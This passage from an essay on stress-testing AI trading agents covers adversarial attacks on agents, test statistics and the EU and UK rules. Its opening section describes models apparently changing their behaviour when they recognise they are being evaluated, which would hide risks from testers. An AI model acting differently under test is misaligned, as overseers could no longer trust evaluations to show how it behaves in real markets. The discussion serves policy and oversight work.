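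It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on open models' answers. Kaplan found no sign that his most test-like questions gave different results from the others, though he could not rule out a difference. He also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Breeden listed models behaving differently in testing among the possible surprises that central banks should prepare for.

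A simulated market can look very artificial. Lopez-Lira's market had one share with a fixed dividend, and the program told the agents the exact return on cash. An agent that suspects it is being tested might trade more carefully than usual, which would make the market look too stable. Or it might take more risks, because a model may behave badly if it thinks its actions have no consequences, as Li and colleagues point out. The tester therefore can't assume that the test overstates the risk.

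Adding more agents does not average the error away either, because copies of the same model may all recognise the test. Suppose each of 100 agents would sell 2 units after a 1 per cent price fall in a real market but only 1 unit in a test, and 150 units of sales lower the price by 1 per cent. The simulated fire-sale ratio is 0.67, safely below 1, but the ratio in the real market would be 1.33.

More realistic prices, news and trading tools would make a simulation harder for agents to recognise. Replaying a famous crash may not, because a model could identify it and use training data about what happened next. The tester can also run simulations that differ in realism. If the agents trade the same way in all of them, recognition probably matters less. The tester can also compare the agents' simulated orders with their real ones after similar small price falls during a pilot. But a severe crash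 may itself lead an agent to treat the situation as a test, which small falls would not reveal.

### Adversaries, and limits that computing cannot remove

Ordinary testing samples situations that might arise, so it can miss failures that are rare in normal trading. Their rarity offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for the situation that does the most damage. Suppose one market situation in a million makes every copy of an agent sell everything. A tester who tries 10,000 random situations has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. An attacker who has a copy of the agent and tries five million has a better than 99 per cent chance, and can then try to create that situation in the real market.

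The attacker may not need the exact agent, because an open model that behaves similarly might be good enough for the search. Breeden said that open models might be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that people could break through their safeguards. Sato and colleagues point out that anyone with even a crude ability to extrapolate can also exploit agents that learn in a regular way. A trader who knows that agents always sell after a 4 per cent fall could bet on a lower price and then try to cause that fall.

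A tester can respond by searching for damaging situations instead of sampling them at random, and by paying outsiders to do the same. If they find nothing, that is evidence about the attacks they tried, but attackers can invent others after the release. Limits on how much the agents can sell apply even if nobody foresaw the attack.

More computing power would make such searches more thorough and allow simulations with more agents and possible actions, though these simulations quickly become enormous. In Sanders and colleagues' games, ten players with ten actions each need a table of 100 billion payoffs, and 20 players would need one with 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Better methods can also make larger simulations possible.

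Other limits do not depend on computing speed. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021) showed that learning players can imitate essentially any pattern of behaviour, even in games with simple tables of payoffs. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) that such players can carry out any computation that a computer can. So no method can decide, for every game, whether the players will ever reach a given state, such as an equilibrium.

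The proof rules out a general test for whether a population of learning agents will ever crash. Many games are still simple enough to analyse, and a tester can find out whether a particular simulation crashes within 1,000 rounds by running it for that long. Computing power also can't supply information that does not exist yet, such as how a model that nobody has trained will trade. A tester can give a firmer answer about a fixed period, with named versions of the agents and stated rules, but will need to run the simulation again when any of these changes.

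## From simulation results to a deployment decision

Once a simulation has run, someone has to decide whether to release the agents, how many to release, and with what limits. A regulator could use the results to pass or fail the agents, to rank safeguards, or to search for conditions that cause a collapse. These uses need different levels of confidence in the model.

### A pass mark, a ranking or a search

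In this invented example, AI agents would sell 400 units in a crisis. Slower trading would cut that to 300 in the critical period, and a cap on sales would cut it to 200. The steady and kinked price rules, which fit data from calm markets equally well, give these results:

| Safeguard | Units sold | Price fall, steady rule | Price fall, kinked rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 2% | 5% |
| Slower trading | 300 | 1.5% | 3% |
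| Cap on sales | 200 | 1% | 1% |

If the pass mark is a fall of no more than 2.5 per cent, agents without any safeguard pass under the steady rule and fail under the kinked one. The regulator would have to know which rule is right, but can't determine that from the data. Applying a pass mark means using the simulation's results as a forecast, so the numbers have to be accurate.

The ranking is the same under both rules, and under any other rule in which heavier selling lowers the price further. An error that affects every safeguard in the same direction often leaves their order unchanged. The ranking can still be wrong when an assumption affects one safeguard more than another. In Kohli's simulation, the better remedy depended on which risk rule the agents followed. A tester should check that the order holds under every plausible setting. Even if it does, the best safeguard may still be too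 weak, because a ranking only compares the options.

The search starts from a failure and works back to what could cause it. Banks call this reverse stress testing. If failure means a price fall of 3 per cent, sales of 600 units would cause it under the steady rule, but only 300 are needed under the kinked one. The tester looks for populations, instructions and news stories that would make the agents sell 300 units. The tester doesn't have to estimate how likely each combination is, and people can check each one by rerunning the agents with different wording, looking at what instructions customers really give, or asking dealers how much they would buy.

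If the simulation model is wrong, using it to search for failures does less harm than using it as a pass/fail test, because a false alarm leads to an investigation instead of an automatic ban. If the investigation confirms the problem, the developer has a reason to delay the release or add a limit. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

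### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a tester runs a simulation 300 times and never sees a collapse. If the chance of a collapse in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup>.

The probability of a clean result is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, and lower for any higher p. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is therefore about 1 per cent per run. For n clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n.

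Whether a 1 per cent chance of collapse per run is reassuring depends on what a run represents. If each run is an ordinary trading day, it would mean two or three collapses in a year of 250 days. Showing that collapses happen less than once in ten years would take about 7,500 runs without a collapse. If each run instead begins with a shock that occurs once in five years, a 1 per cent chance means one collapse from such a shock in 500 years. Those runs would not measure the risk of collapses that begin on a quiet day.

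The bound also assumes that the simulation is right. All 300 runs may use the same price rule, the same human traders and the same guesses about rival agents. Repeating them tests the effects of chance but not those shared assumptions. For example, give the simulation a 10 per cent probability of being wrong in a way that hides collapses, and suppose the real chance of a collapse would then be 20 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent when the simulation is right, the overall figure is

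0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

Only better evidence about the market or the agents could bring this below 2 per cent, even after a million runs of the simulation.

Developers could also get a clean result by repeating the test. If p is really 1 per cent, each set of 300 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no collapse. A developer who makes a trivial change after each failure and starts again has about an even chance of getting a clean set within 14 attempts. Developers should therefore register each set before running it and report every result.

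### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

The nearest legal precedent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using or substantially updating them. A firm's tests have to show that the algorithm:

- does not behave in unintended ways
- meets the firm's legal obligations
- follows the rules and works with the systems of the exchanges it uses
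- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and allows the firm to switch it off if necessary.

The firm must do most of this testing in an environment separate from its live trading systems. It can build one or use one from an exchange, a vendor or the company that gives it market access, but it stays fully responsible for the tests. A separate conformance test checks that the algorithm passes orders and data correctly to and from the exchange. Someone chosen by the firm's senior management then authorises the release.

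Before release, the firm must also set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on the number of assets it trades and exchanges it uses. Each year the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. The firm needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

The ban on contributing to disorderly trading comes closest to a test for emergent risk. But the testing articles do not require a firm to include rivals' algorithms, or rivals to supply them. The annual stress test doubles the firm's own volume and checks whether its systems can cope, but does not measure how the trades affect prices. Ten firms might each test an algorithm that sells 40 units in a crisis and find that it lowers the price by 0.2 per cent. Together, the ten algorithms would sell 400 units and lower the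 price by 2 or 5 per cent, depending on the price rule.

The testing requirements don't cover some AI advice, because they exclude algorithms that only make investment decisions and leave a person to carry out the trades manually. Thousands of people could follow the same model's advice and sell at once, even though these rules didn't require anyone to test the model.

The regulation does not mention AI, but in February the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance for national supervisors that does. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, but the guidance is not binding. Britain has its own version of the testing rules in *Resilience of trading systems*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave.

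Firms remain responsible for software they buy and must know enough about it to comply. That is difficult when a model provider changes the software without changing its version name. Firms have a duty to test again after a substantial update, but they may not know that one has happened.

### What British authorities plan

In January, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the tests were meant to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems trigger.

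In her April reply, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit the Bank of England to a separate AI test of firms. She said the Bank was developing scenarios for the effects of AI investment and adoption on the economy and markets, adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and simulating herding by trading agents. In June she said the simulations could also explore whether to build public policy goals into agents' objectives, and whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown.

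The Bank of England had still not decided in October whether to run a market-wide AI test. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that AI-related turmoil was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that since the spring AI had been "a very big issue for us in terms of cyber".

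The October survey by the Bank and the FCA shows how much freedom firms give their agents. Business Quarter reports that 80 per cent of firms answering the full survey used agents to support human decisions, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent reported conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent reported broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents, not just trading.

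In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority and independence.

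The most definite plans concern cyber and operational resilience. They appear in Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), whose title could easily suggest a test of trading agents:

| Work | What it examines | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | How firms and the sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services | Planned for 2027 |
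| CBEST, the Bank's security testing framework | Whether firms can withstand more capable attackers | Update under way |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Coordination during simultaneous incidents involving advanced AI | Scheduled for December |
| Private markets exercise | A global downturn that includes a fall in AI companies' valuations | Final report due in 2027 |
| Next system-wide exercise | AI turmoil is one option | No decision reported |
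| Project Logos | How AI portfolio managers behave in a simulated market | No published results |

A bank could pass every cyber test and still use agents that sell at the same time as everyone else's. A fall in AI companies' share prices can also cause a crisis, even if people make all the trades. Only Project Logos directly examines the joint behaviour of AI agents in markets, and the BIS describes it as a foundation for "future exploratory analysis". None of these announcements sets a test that a population of trading agents must pass before release.

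### Who could run the test

Anderson found two group tests in AI developers' system cards, so developers can test agents together before release. The tests do not show that any laboratory's rules require this, and Anderson's search did not establish what laboratories require internally. Even if a developer had to run such a test, it would miss agents that run on competitors' models.

In a shared marketplace with agreed rules, the operator could require a joint test for entry. Open environments may have nobody with that authority, and Reid and colleagues conclude that controls there increasingly depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

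In finance, an exchange could run the test for its own market, but agents also spread losses between markets. A central bank or a securities regulator is better placed to cover several. It would need to know:

- the model and version behind each group of agents, and any changes to them
- how much money the agents control and how much they borrow
- the fixed rules that can force them to sell
- the orders they place in each test scenario.

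Some of this information should already exist, because the EU regulation requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for every order. If firms also recorded the AI model's version, a regulator could see whether agents from many firms depend on the same model.

Britain's regime for critical third parties, which covers important suppliers to the financial system, could give regulators some oversight of AI developers. But it focuses on failures or disruptions in a supplier's service, and a model could run without interruption and still lead thousands of agents to sell at the same time. The Treasury had designated no suppliers by April, and Bruce reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia".

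### Starting small, with a limit on the total

A staged release makes sense when the possible harm grows faster than the benefit. Suppose releasing all the agents would bring £50 million in benefits in the first year, and a crash would cost £10 billion. A full release is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of a crash that year is below 0.5 per cent. The earlier estimate of 2.9 per cent, if it applied to the whole year, would rule out a full release.

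Releasing a tenth of the agents might bring in £5 million. In a crisis, they would sell 40 units instead of 400, which lowers the price by only 0.2 per cent under either price rule. If that fall causes £50 million in losses, release is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a crisis is no more than 10 per cent. A developer should not set the limit alone, because it may receive most of the benefit while other investors bear most of the loss.

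The EU regulation's limits at release are a useful start, but each firm sets its own limits, and a regulator would need to limit the total. If the market can absorb 200 units of selling before the two price rules diverge, ten firms could have 20 units each. When an eleventh firm arrives, either the others give up some of their allowance or the new firm waits. Otherwise, every firm could stay within its limit while total selling exceeded 200 units.

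The regulator could raise the total from 50 to 100 and then to 200 units if the simulation's forecasts prove accurate at each stage. Success at 200 would not justify allowing 400, because the two price rules give very different results at that level.

The agents also need a safe way to stop trading. Cancelling their orders does not reverse trades they have already made or remove the assets they hold. A regulator that made all the agents sell their holdings at once could cause the fire sale it was trying to prevent. Cancelling orders can also do harm if the agents are acting as dealers, because it removes their buy orders from the market. A simulation could compare stopping all the agents with stopping only their sales or slowing them down.

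### Cost, secrecy and false reassurance

Computing cost alone is not a strong objection. At the prices Saxena and colleagues used, 300 runs with 200 agents and 100 steps each would cost between about $300 and $7,000 if each decision took one model call. Even 7,500 runs would cost no more than about $176,000, although more elaborate agents and a wider search would cost more.

The delay is a bigger problem, because the Bank of England's first system-wide exercise took more than a year, while a developer can release several models in a few weeks. A standing test environment with saved scenarios would be faster, and the organiser could reserve the full exercise for large changes. Small firms could share this environment instead of building their own. Exempting them completely would be risky, because many small firms may use the same model.

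Firms will also worry that the test reveals their strategies. Sharing only their agents' orders would reveal less, but someone might still work out from hundreds of rounds of orders when an agent sells. The organiser should therefore show participants only the new price after each round and keep individual orders confidential. The Bank's exercise is a precedent for firms disclosing their trading plans to an authority.

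Secrecy could also let a firm submit a more cautious agent for testing than the one it plans to release. The organiser could require a sealed copy of the tested version and compare that copy's orders with the released agent's trades. The organiser should also be careful about publishing the conditions that caused a collapse, since an attacker could try to recreate them.

The most serious objection is that a reassuring result could lead people to take more risk. If the fire-sale ratio is 0.5 in the test and owners respond by doubling the money their agents control, the ratio rises to 1 and the selling no longer dies out.

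Developers may release the agents anyway, and a test at least gives them a chance to find problems first. This is a good reason to run the test, but not to relax other safeguards when it finds nothing. The regulator could make the result valid only for the model version, number of agents and amount of money tested. Exchanges and brokers could enforce the tested number of agents and amount of money as limits, so that nobody could exceed them without a new test.
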